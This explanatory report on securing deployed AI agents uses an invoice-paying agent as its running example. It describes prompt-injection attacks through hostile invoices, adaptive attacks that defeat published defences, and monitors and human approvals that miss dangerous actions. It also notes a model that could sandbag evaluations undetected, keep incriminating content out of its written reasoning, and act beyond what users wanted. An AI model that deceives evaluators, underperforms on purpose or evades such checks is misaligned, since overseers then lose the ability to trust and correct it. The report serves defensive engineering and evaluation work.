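LiteLLM is a widely used software package that lets an application send requests to many language models. On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions appeared on PyPI, the index from which most Python programmers install packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that they contained code to collect passwords, cloud access keys and similar secrets and send them to an outside server. If an accounts-payable agent used one of these versions, attackers could have stolen its credentials for the supplier database and the bank, even if its model read every invoice correctly.

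The attackers seem to have come in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the malicious releases to an access token exposed through the scanner. Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) says PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, three hours after the upload. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the package up to 16:00 that day to check their systems.

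Checking the malicious LiteLLM files against the hashes on PyPI would not have exposed them, because the attackers had uploaded them through a genuine account and the hashes matched. Customers who had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version were safe, including those who used its official ready-made image. A separate signature might have protected the others if they had checked it and the attackers could not reach the signing key. If the same compromised system had both signed and uploaded the files, the signature would have been valid too.

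LiteLLM already had an automated release process, but by its own early account the attackers bypassed it and uploaded directly. Such a process is meant to act as a release gate, a series of checks that a new version must pass before it reaches users. The checks might include signatures, security scans, a set of attack tests and approval by a second person. The gate can guarantee that every version has passed these checks only if every release has to go through it, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires. At LiteLLM, an exposed token made it possible to publish without going through the gate. The company has since added isolated build environments and stricter gates, and it now signs its images. These are sensible repairs, though LiteLLM is reporting on its own work.

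A gate can also miss problems that its checks don't cover. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained would have passed any gate that tested only benchmark scores. The company with the accounts-payable agent needs its own gate too, because the developer can update the model that the company uses over the internet. The company can keep a fixed set of ordinary and hostile invoices, test each new version on them, and stay on the old version if the results get worse.

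### Keeping the weights from thieves

Anyone who copies a model's parameters, also called its weights, has the model. A thief can remove the copy's safety training, or test attacks on the copy in private until one works and then use that attack against companies that run the original.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, proposed five security levels, defined by the attackers that a developer should be able to withstand. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote it. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 5 is for a developer that is a priority target of a state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements, describes it as security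 that "could plausibly thwart" attacks by such a state, which is a careful expert judgement offered without proof.

It is hard to find out which level any developer meets. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres published by the research organisation FAR.AI, could give only a personal estimate because nobody states the levels publicly. Developers describe their defences in their own terms. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new controls primarily targeted sophisticated attackers outside governments, which sounds closest to level 3. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by one of the RAND report's authors, calls for a national effort to reach the top level, which suggests the industry has not reached it yet.

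Protecting the weights also doesn't protect the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to training methods and design know-how, and lists 44 ways to steal them. Keeping the weights on a few guarded machines doesn't stop an employee from revealing a valuable technique in a short conversation.

### When the developer publishes the weights

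Some developers give the weights away, so theft is no longer the concern. They can no longer withdraw the model, watch for misuse, block an abusive customer or make anyone install a corrected version. People can also retrain their copies, for example to stop the model from refusing requests. Tallam notes that open-source projects increasingly build input filters and output monitoring into their models, but if a filter is separate software, anyone running it can switch it off.

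Published models also pass between many parties. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, warns that an attacker can replace a model with malware or that a developer may have trained it on poisoned data, and says that attackers have already exploited some of these weaknesses. Signing a model helps customers detect a replaced file, but they have to rely on the developer's disclosures to learn about poisoned data.

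An open model still has advantages for the company that pays invoices. The company can keep one version for years, check its hash every time the agent starts, and avoid sending suppliers' bank details to an outside developer. But it must also handle the monitoring, retesting and updates that a developer would otherwise do. If researchers find a backdoor in the model, the company itself has to find out about it and replace the model.

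## How is a deployed agent kept from doing more than it should?

Even with a carefully chosen model, the accounts-payable agent will eventually propose something it shouldn't, because of a hostile invoice or a misreading. Engineers therefore put several controls between the model's output and its effects. Microsoft (2025) divides such controls into deterministic and probabilistic defences. A deterministic defence, such as the payment limit, guarantees that a particular attack fails, whatever the model outputs. A probabilistic defence, such as a second model that scans invoices for suspicious instructions, only makes the attack less likely to succeed.

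Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but says they are not always available, since reliably detecting prompt injection is still an open research problem. It says it designs its products so that an injection that gets through does not harm customers. It also advises customers to assume that injection is inevitable and to build systems that contain it.

### Identity and short-lived credentials

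When the agent requests a supplier's record, the database first has to establish who is asking, which it can't do if the agent shares the finance manager's password. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for customers rather than an account of OpenAI's own defences, recommends giving every agent an identity separate from any employee's. For one invoice, the arrangement could work like this:

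1. A clerk assigns the invoice to the agent. An identity service issues a task token, a digital pass that names the clerk, the running copy of the agent and the permitted purpose.
2. The program around the model exchanges the token for a narrower credential, which allows it to read supplier records for the next five minutes.
3. The database checks that the credential covers this particular request.
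4. The credential expires.

The program keeps the credential out of the text that the model reads, so malicious instructions in an invoice can't trick the model into repeating it. If someone steals the credential anyway, it works on only one database and expires within five minutes. The keys that the malicious LiteLLM packages collected would have been much less useful to the attackers if they had expired that quickly.

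This layer works only if the identity service is sound and the database checks the credential's scope. It does not stop an agent from misusing a valid credential. It also tends to weaken with use, because long tasks fail when a credential expires halfway through, and the easiest fix is to make credentials last longer.

### Least privilege and the Rule of Two

OpenAI gives an example of an agent that exceeds its task while staying within its technical permissions. An invoice agent notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices can still be processed. The payee and amount may be permitted, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Permission to pay a supplier is therefore too broad, and the company should limit the agent to paying approved invoices.

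Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) argue in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that an agent's permissions should change with its task. An agent helping with creative writing, for instance, should be unable to delete files during that task. OpenAI suggests judging a design by its "maximum completed effect", the worst outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If an agent only adds proposed payments to a queue, the worst outcome is a false proposal. But if the bank interface automatically pays anything under 500 dollars, the worst outcome is a series of false payments up to the monthly cap.

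Permissions tend to grow. OpenAI points out that a connector that can only read data today may gain the ability to change it in the next update. People also widen permissions to save themselves trouble. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked by default before running a command until August 2026, when Anthropic changed the default for several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written standing rules that approve some commands in advance. Anthropic counted 5 percent with rules that allow any command and another 43 percent with rules that are nearly as broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

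Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for dangerous combinations. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An accounts-payable agent that pays invoices on its own has all the properties listed in Meta's rule, so it needs human approval or another reliable check. The company could instead remove one of the properties. If the agent reads only invoices from known suppliers, an attacker has to take over a supplier's mailbox to reach it. If the agent can only propose payments, a clerk or a checking program reviews each one before any money is sent.

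The rule is easy to apply, but it covers only the worst consequences of injection. Meta says the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a compliant design can still fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. Applying the rule to each session separately is also risky for an agent with memory, because a false note from one session can influence a payment in the next even if each session looks acceptable on its own.

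### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six agent designs that limit what untrusted text can influence. The principle behind them is that once a model has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What it gives up |
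|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger a listed action through a manipulated request | Every request the designers did not foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data | Change the contents of an action, such as the text of an email | Tasks where the next step depends on the last result |
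| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged | Tasks that can't be split up this way |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Falsify the data that passes through | Tasks where the planner has to read the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | Falsify the data that passes through | Tasks the model can't program in advance |
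| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Manipulate the first step, such as a search | Answers that take up details of the request |

The dual LLM pattern would suit the accounts-payable agent. The planning model calls the reading model to find the account number in the invoice, but receives only a label, such as ACCOUNT. It then requests a payment proposal for ACCOUNT, and ordinary software fills in the number. An instruction in the invoice to email out the supplier list never reaches the model that can send email. An attacker can still make the reading model return a false account number, so the company needs the program that compares the number with its supplier register.

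The loss of usefulness is small here because processing an invoice takes nearly the same steps every time. It is larger for an agent that writes software. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for such an agent, it receives other people's code and documentation only as a strictly formatted description of functions, perhaps with names limited to 30 characters. It can't read the explanations and examples that a human programmer would look at first. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge the loss of usefulness in each of ten applications by reasoning and do not measure how many tasks an agent would fail.

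They think general-purpose agents, which are supposed to handle any task with powerful tools and outside data, are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences rely on the current kind of language model. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several patterns.

### Checking every tool call

In the design that Díaz and colleagues describe, when the agent requests an action, such as adding a payment to the queue, a policy engine intercepts the request. The engine is ordinary software outside the model that applies fixed rules to allow the action, block it or ask the user. In their example, it blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. Rules can also depend on the agent's earlier steps. For example, a rule might stop the agent from sending email outside the company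 just after it has read data from a suspicious source, unless the user approves.

Engineers can test and audit a policy engine, and its limits hold even if an attacker controls the model completely. However, every request has to go through it, and someone has to write the rules. Díaz and colleagues concede that writing rules for a large set of actions is hard, and that a fixed rule often lacks context. For example, sending an email after reading a document may be what the user wanted, or it may be theft. The rules also become outdated whenever the company adds a tool.

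Google therefore adds model-based defences, including small "guard models" trained to recognise attacks. Díaz and colleagues say these handle context better but can't provide guarantees. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) calls the framework "aspirational" in its summary, so it is unclear how much of it Google has in use.

In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Google's Chrome team describes a second model that reviews each action the browser's agent proposes and vetoes any that don't serve the user's goal (Parker, 2025). This reviewer sees only a description of the action and never the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Parker gives no figures for how often the reviewer misses a bad action or blocks a good one.

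Microsoft reports a similar mix of probabilistic and deterministic defenses. It marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, and it runs a classifier called Prompt Shields to detect attacks. Both methods are probabilistic. It has also blocked some routes for data leaks regardless of what the model outputs. For example, an outside researcher showed that an answer could leak data through an embedded image. Microsoft says it then blocked that route deterministically and looked for variants.

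### Isolation

An approved action can run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent's software can reach. The accounts-payable agent needs to reach only the supplier database, the payment queue and the model. If a tampered text extractor tries to send bank details to an unknown server, the sandbox blocks the connection. OpenAI reminds its customers that the program running the agent's loop does not provide this protection by itself.

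Tools inside the sandbox should also do only what the agent's task requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a standard command for finding files, which can also execute code on the files it finds. An agent that only needs to find files should have a search tool that can't execute code.

Chrome's agent has to visit many websites, so a fully closed environment would make it useless. Parker describes a design with two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. A component that never sees web content decides which sites go on the lists. At launch, the Chrome team had built only a simpler version that tracks the second list.

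Isolation depends on the sandbox having no exploitable flaws and on the permitted connections being harmless. The first assumption failed at several AI developers in 2026. The second can fail too, since an agent that may email suppliers can email them the wrong data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because engineers must configure every new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. A company that keeps adding exceptions, such as one for exchange rates and another for a courier's tracking page, may end up with a sandbox that restricts very little.

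### Human approval

A person is usually the last check on high-stakes or irreversible actions. Microsoft says it relies on the user's explicit consent where it can't sufficiently detect or mitigate the harm. In Outlook, for instance, its assistant can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Chrome's agent asks before it opens certain banking or medical sites, and Parker says the agent will try to pause before making a purchase or sending a message.

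Human approval works only if the person pays attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests to run a command. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. In each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

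Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 and let 110 through.

These results come from Anthropic's explanation of why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were not risking their own code, and people may be more careful with their employer's money. Still, the decline over a session is hard to dismiss, and a clerk who approves 50 payments in an afternoon is in a similar position. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

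Asking for approval less often probably helps. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual commands. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because users may reject a plan when they dislike the approach, but the difference suggests that people still exercise judgement when a request calls for it. For the accounts-payable agent, the company could ask the clerk only about new or changed bank accounts, and show the account number from the register next to the one on the invoice.

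### Ten malicious actions in a million

A company with many agents can't have people approve every action, so it uses monitoring software that raises an alarm when an action looks malicious. Suppose the agents take a million actions a day, ten of them malicious, and the software catches 99 percent of malicious actions but also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless ones.

> true alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
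>
> false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. At five minutes each, investigating the day's alarms would take 833 hours, or more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. After a few hundred false alarms, those people would presumably pay about as much attention as Anthropic's testers did. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

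Staged review reduces the problem by running a quick, strict check first and a more careful one on whatever it flags. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code works this way. Fixed rules first let through actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files. A model then gives a quick yes or no on the rest, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

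Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted:

| | False alarms | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 9 to 30 percent. If the same rates applied to the million actions, the company would catch eight of the ten malicious actions but have about 4,000 false alarms a day, which is still far too many for people to investigate.

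Anthropic deals with false alarms by sending most refusals back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the job. A false alarm then usually leads to one more attempt and takes no staff time. A person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. But a hijacked agent also gets more attempts. If each of three attempts had an independent 17 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 43 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because similar attempts will often get the same answer.

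The company can also reduce the number of actions that need judging. Suppose 950,000 of the million are lookups that can't change or send anything, and all ten malicious actions are among the other 50,000. If the original detector checked only those 50,000, it would raise about 500 false alarms. This depends on the earlier layers being sound, because fixed permissions are what make the lookups harmless.

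There is little published data on how much such checks slow or disrupt an agent's work. Anthropic says the classifier adds a small amount of processing to each action but gives no figure for the delay. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer that found at least one refusal in roughly 10 percent of its sessions, without separating justified refusals from false alarms. Anthropic also says that business users of the classifier complete about 25 percent more code changes, but these users chose to use it and may have been more productive anyway.

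### Logs, stopping and undoing

Some harmful actions will get past every check, and the company then has to find out what happened. OpenAI recommends recording at least who started the task, which agent acted, what it did and where, who or what approved it, and what changed. It also advises removing sensitive content from these records, because a complete record of every invoice would be a target for theft.

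An attacker, or an agent told to clean up, may try to alter the log. A separate program should therefore write it, and the agent should have no permission to edit it. The program can include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks its link to the next and reveals the tampering. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to a system that person can't reach. The hashes can't reveal an action that the program never recorded. The log is also of little use if people read it only after a supplier complains.

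OpenAI explains that stopping an agent takes two separate operations, ending its task and cancelling its credentials. A credential that the agent has already passed to another service may remain valid after the task ends, and cancelling it doesn't stop work already under way. If the accounts-payable agent starts proposing fraudulent payments, the company has to halt the agent, revoke its credentials and freeze the queue. OpenAI recommends practising this before giving agents broad autonomy, which seems wise because an untested procedure may well miss one of these steps.

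How much of the damage the company can undo depends on what the agent was allowed to finish. The company can restore the supplier database from a backup, but it can't recall bank details that have been sent outside the company. It also has to remove any false notes from the agent's memory, or the fraud may start again when the agent resumes work. Payments are hard to reverse, so the company could hold payments to new accounts for two days. This would give people time to notice a fraud and cancel the payment, but some honest suppliers would be paid late.

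## What does surviving an attack test prove?

Before the accounts-payable agent goes live, the company hires testers to attack it. Suppose they try ten hostile invoices on each of 100 payment tasks, and 20 of the 1,000 invoices get a false account number into the queue. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Here, the attacker succeeds in 2 percent of attempts. If the 20 successes were spread across 15 tasks, the rate is 15 percent of tasks. Both figures are correct, so a vendor can choose which to advertise and would probably choose the lower one.

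The gap can be much wider. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute among the sponsors. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their own rules, across 22 models and 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4 percent. The organisers' main measure, the success rate per user session, averaged 12.7 percent. Counted by type of misbehaviour, the rate was 100 percent, because attackers eventually got every model to commit every type. Attacks hidden in outside data, such as an invoice, succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks directly from the user.

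### Attackers who adapt

Testers can use a fixed attack set, a stored collection of hostile texts that they run against each new version. This takes little effort and makes versions easy to compare. An adaptive attacker instead studies the defence and changes each new attempt based on which earlier ones failed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, attacking each with a method suited to it. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The automated attacks in the new tests repeatedly tried candidate texts, scored the results and used the scores to produce better candidates. The success rate rose above 90 percent against most of the defences. One model trained to resist injected instructions failed against 2 percent of a fixed set of attacks and 96 percent of adaptive ones. Another defence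 relied partly on attackers not knowing how it worked. Attackers succeeded 76 percent of the time without that knowledge and 95 percent with it, so the secrecy gave little protection.

More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

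Unlike a criminal emailing invoices, the attackers in this study had plenty of computing power and, in some tests, could see how suspicious a detector rated each attempt. All 12 defences depended on how a model responds to text, so the results don't apply to a payment limit enforced by ordinary software. But for defences that do depend on a model's response, a score near zero on a fixed set of attacks is very weak evidence of security. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks had a 50 percent success rate against eight other defences.

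Making the fixed set of attacks bigger may not help much. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which one automated attack tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained a small model on each collection. The model trained on the larger collection did worse against unfamiliar attacks, which hijacked 19 of 40 tasks at worst, compared with 11 for the other model. The test was small, and the researchers chose the 40 tasks because they were known weak spots, but the pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers attribute it to the tools repeatedly rewording a few successful attacks. A vendor that claims to have tested thousands of attacks may therefore have tested only a few dozen ideas.

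### One model, many scores

Gray Swan's next competition required attackers to make the agent do harm and hide the attack from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

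Opus 4.5's results on other tests show how much the choice of test affects the score. The last three rows come from a separate Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, which The Decoder describes in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
| Replay of attacks that had worked on at least one model | 2.5% |
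| Competition, scenarios broken at least once | 35.1% |
| Strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Strong attacks, within 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Strong attacks, within 100 attempts | 63% |

The source of the attacks also makes a large difference. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. A developer could therefore get an excellent score by testing with attacks collected from weaker models.

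Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as measures of security in real use. Attacking was easier because the attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, but they had only one turn. The rates also look more precise than they are. For agents that use tools, the paper gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.68 to 4.96 percent. An interval that narrow is justified only if the attempts are independent, but a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and many of their attacks were near copies.

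### A hundred attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

> 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1 percent and k = 100, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 63 percent. An attacker can easily send a company 100 emails, so limiting the success rate to 1 percent per attempt offers little protection.

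Real results don't follow the formula exactly. For Opus 4.5, a rate of 4.7 percent per attempt would predict 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent, probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others are very hard. Suppose attacks on a set of 100 tasks succeed 1 percent of the time on average. If every task has a 1 percent chance of being broken at each attempt, about 63 will have been broken after 100 attempts each. If one task always breaks and the others never do, only one will have been broken, however long the attacker keeps trying. A test with one attempt per task can't distinguish these cases, so testers have to measure repeated attempts directly.

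An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than the formula predicts. According to VentureBeat, when the testing company Promptfoo tried to get GPT-5.2 to break its safety rules, the attacks' success rate rose from 4.3 percent at baseline to 78.5 percent when they took several turns of conversation.

### The figures in recent system cards

Developers report such tests in system cards, documents published with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections per query, compared with 96.23 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI used the same approach, an automated attacker called GPT-Red, to both train and test Astra, so the model may have learned to resist this attacker better than it would resist others.

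Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives results for one attack attempt and for 15. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes them alongside competitors' results. Gray Swan has since published its own tracker, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports its results.

| Model | Who reported it | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
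|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1 | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 15 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan | 15 | 94.3% |

The two single-attempt figures are almost equal but come from different tests, so they don't show that Astra and Opus 5 are equally secure. According to TechFeed, the benchmark for Opus 5 has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. That is a fixed collection, and an attacker who adapted to Opus 5 might succeed more often.

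Gray Swan's tracker is the closest thing to an independent check, although it covers newer models and so doesn't replicate the developers' figures. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also has business ties to the industry, having developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's Nemotron model still had the worst prompt-injection result, which suggests that Gray Swan didn't favor the company.

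A buyer should also check whether the developer tested the model alone or the whole product. VentureBeat reports that single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.8 as a programming agent succeeded 7.03 percent of the time without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 2.09 percent with them. Attackers hijacked the browser agent 31 percent of the time before the safeguards took effect.

Benchmarks also go out of date. In 2025, most agents broke their rules on nearly every type of misbehaviour within 10 to 100 attacks from the first competition's collection. By 2026, 0.1 percent of single attacks on a benchmark from that competition succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview, and the success rate stayed near zero after 100 attempts, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the model's system card. The score alone can't show whether the model is far more robust in general or its training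 covered similar attacks. Anthropic has since replaced the benchmark, and *GPT-Red* (2026) says that OpenAI's latest models already scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to measure further progress.

### When nothing gets through

Sometimes no attack succeeds at all. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually treat a value of p as ruled out if it would make the observed result less than 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

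> p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 3/129, or 2.3 percent. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The result is very good, but the test was too small to show that browser-based prompt injection is solved.

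The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) discusses a test of auto mode in Claude Code, where a classifier approves commands in place of the user. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. If the 720 runs are independent, the upper bound is 0.4 percent. But if the ten runs of a scenario nearly always turn out the same way, there are effectively only 72 trials, and the bound is 4.2 percent.

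The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for auto mode, and it succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time. His sample was small, but even a few successes at that rate are far outside either bound. The bounds were calculated correctly, but they applied only to attacks like those in the test, and Rehberger used a different one.

Let f(x) be the chance that the agent fails on input x. A test estimates the average of f(x) over the inputs the testers chose, but an attacker looks for the input where f(x) is largest. The average can be one in a billion even when the largest value is 1, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses inputs after the test, however many trials were run.

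A company can get a more relevant bound by counting attackers instead of attacks. Suppose it hires 30 independent teams, tells each how the agent works and gives each a week to attack it. If none succeeds, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 10 percent of such teams would succeed in a week. This bound applies to real attackers only if they resemble the hired teams, and someone prepared to spend three months may not.

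### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before language models, even for systems that nobody was attacking. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed how much testing it would take to demonstrate very low failure rates. Aviation uses targets of around one failure in a billion hours for its most critical functions. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating such a rate takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 34 years. The company has a similar problem at a smaller scale. To show that its agent makes at most one wrong payment per million invoices, it would need three million test invoices without an error. At its normal volume of 1,000 a month, that would take 250 years, and the company would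 have to start again after any change to the model.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether redundancy could avoid the problem. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if the same difficult cases defeat both safeguards, the combined rate stays near one in 100. Showing that the misses are independent takes as much testing as measuring the combined rate directly. Independence is especially doubtful when both safeguards are language models. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still got past several detectors used together.

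Littlewood and Strigini (1993) approached the same limit through probability in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose a system has run for time t without failing, and we initially considered every constant failure rate equally plausible. The chance that it will run for a further time s without failing is then

> t / (t + s)

If s equals t, the chance is one half, so an accounts-payable agent that has worked for three months without a wrong payment has an even chance of making none in the next three. Its chance of making none in the next two years is 11 percent. A company can justify more confidence if it has other evidence, such as a simple design or a proof about part of the software. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence with testing helps, but not enough to establish extremely low failure rates for complex software.

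In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from each test by estimating the probability that the model would fail on a query, even when that probability was tiny, rather than only recording whether it failed. They then looked at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million queries will have a one-in-100 chance. Hydrologists use similar mathematics to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

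Jones and colleagues reported useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data and that future queries come from the same population as the test queries. The second assumption is reasonable for ordinary invoices if the company samples them well. It fails when an attacker writes a new kind of invoice, so the method may help most with accidental failures.

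### When the model recognises a test

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Artificial company names or an oddly empty mailbox might reveal that it is a test. Suppose the accounts-payable agent passes 3,000 trials, which would normally give an upper bound of 0.1 percent on its failure rate. If the model recognised 90 percent of them as tests and was more careful in those, only the other 300 show how it behaves in normal use, and the bound rises to 1 percent. If it recognised 99 percent, the bound is 10 percent.

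Nobody can make this correction reliably, because the share of recognised tests is hard to measure. OpenAI counts cases in which Astra's written reasoning mentions how it will be graded or monitored, which misses any recognition that Astra doesn't write down. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. That result doesn't show that Astra would do so without instruction, and OpenAI's other tests found that it respects security restrictions better than Sol. Still, OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to stress that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

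More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI compared the two models in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from use by its own staff, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the other model. The company with the accounts-payable agent could mix test invoices into its normal email, with the bank interface disconnected, so that the model has little basis for telling them from real ones.

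### What attack tests are good for

Testing can still refute a claim of security. If a vendor says that its agent can't be hijacked, one reproducible hijacking proves the vendor wrong. Nasr and colleagues see evaluation this way, as a serious attempt to break a defence, where the best result for the defence is that the attempt fails. A buyer learns more from a failed attempt when the attackers were skilled, knew the design and had plenty of time.

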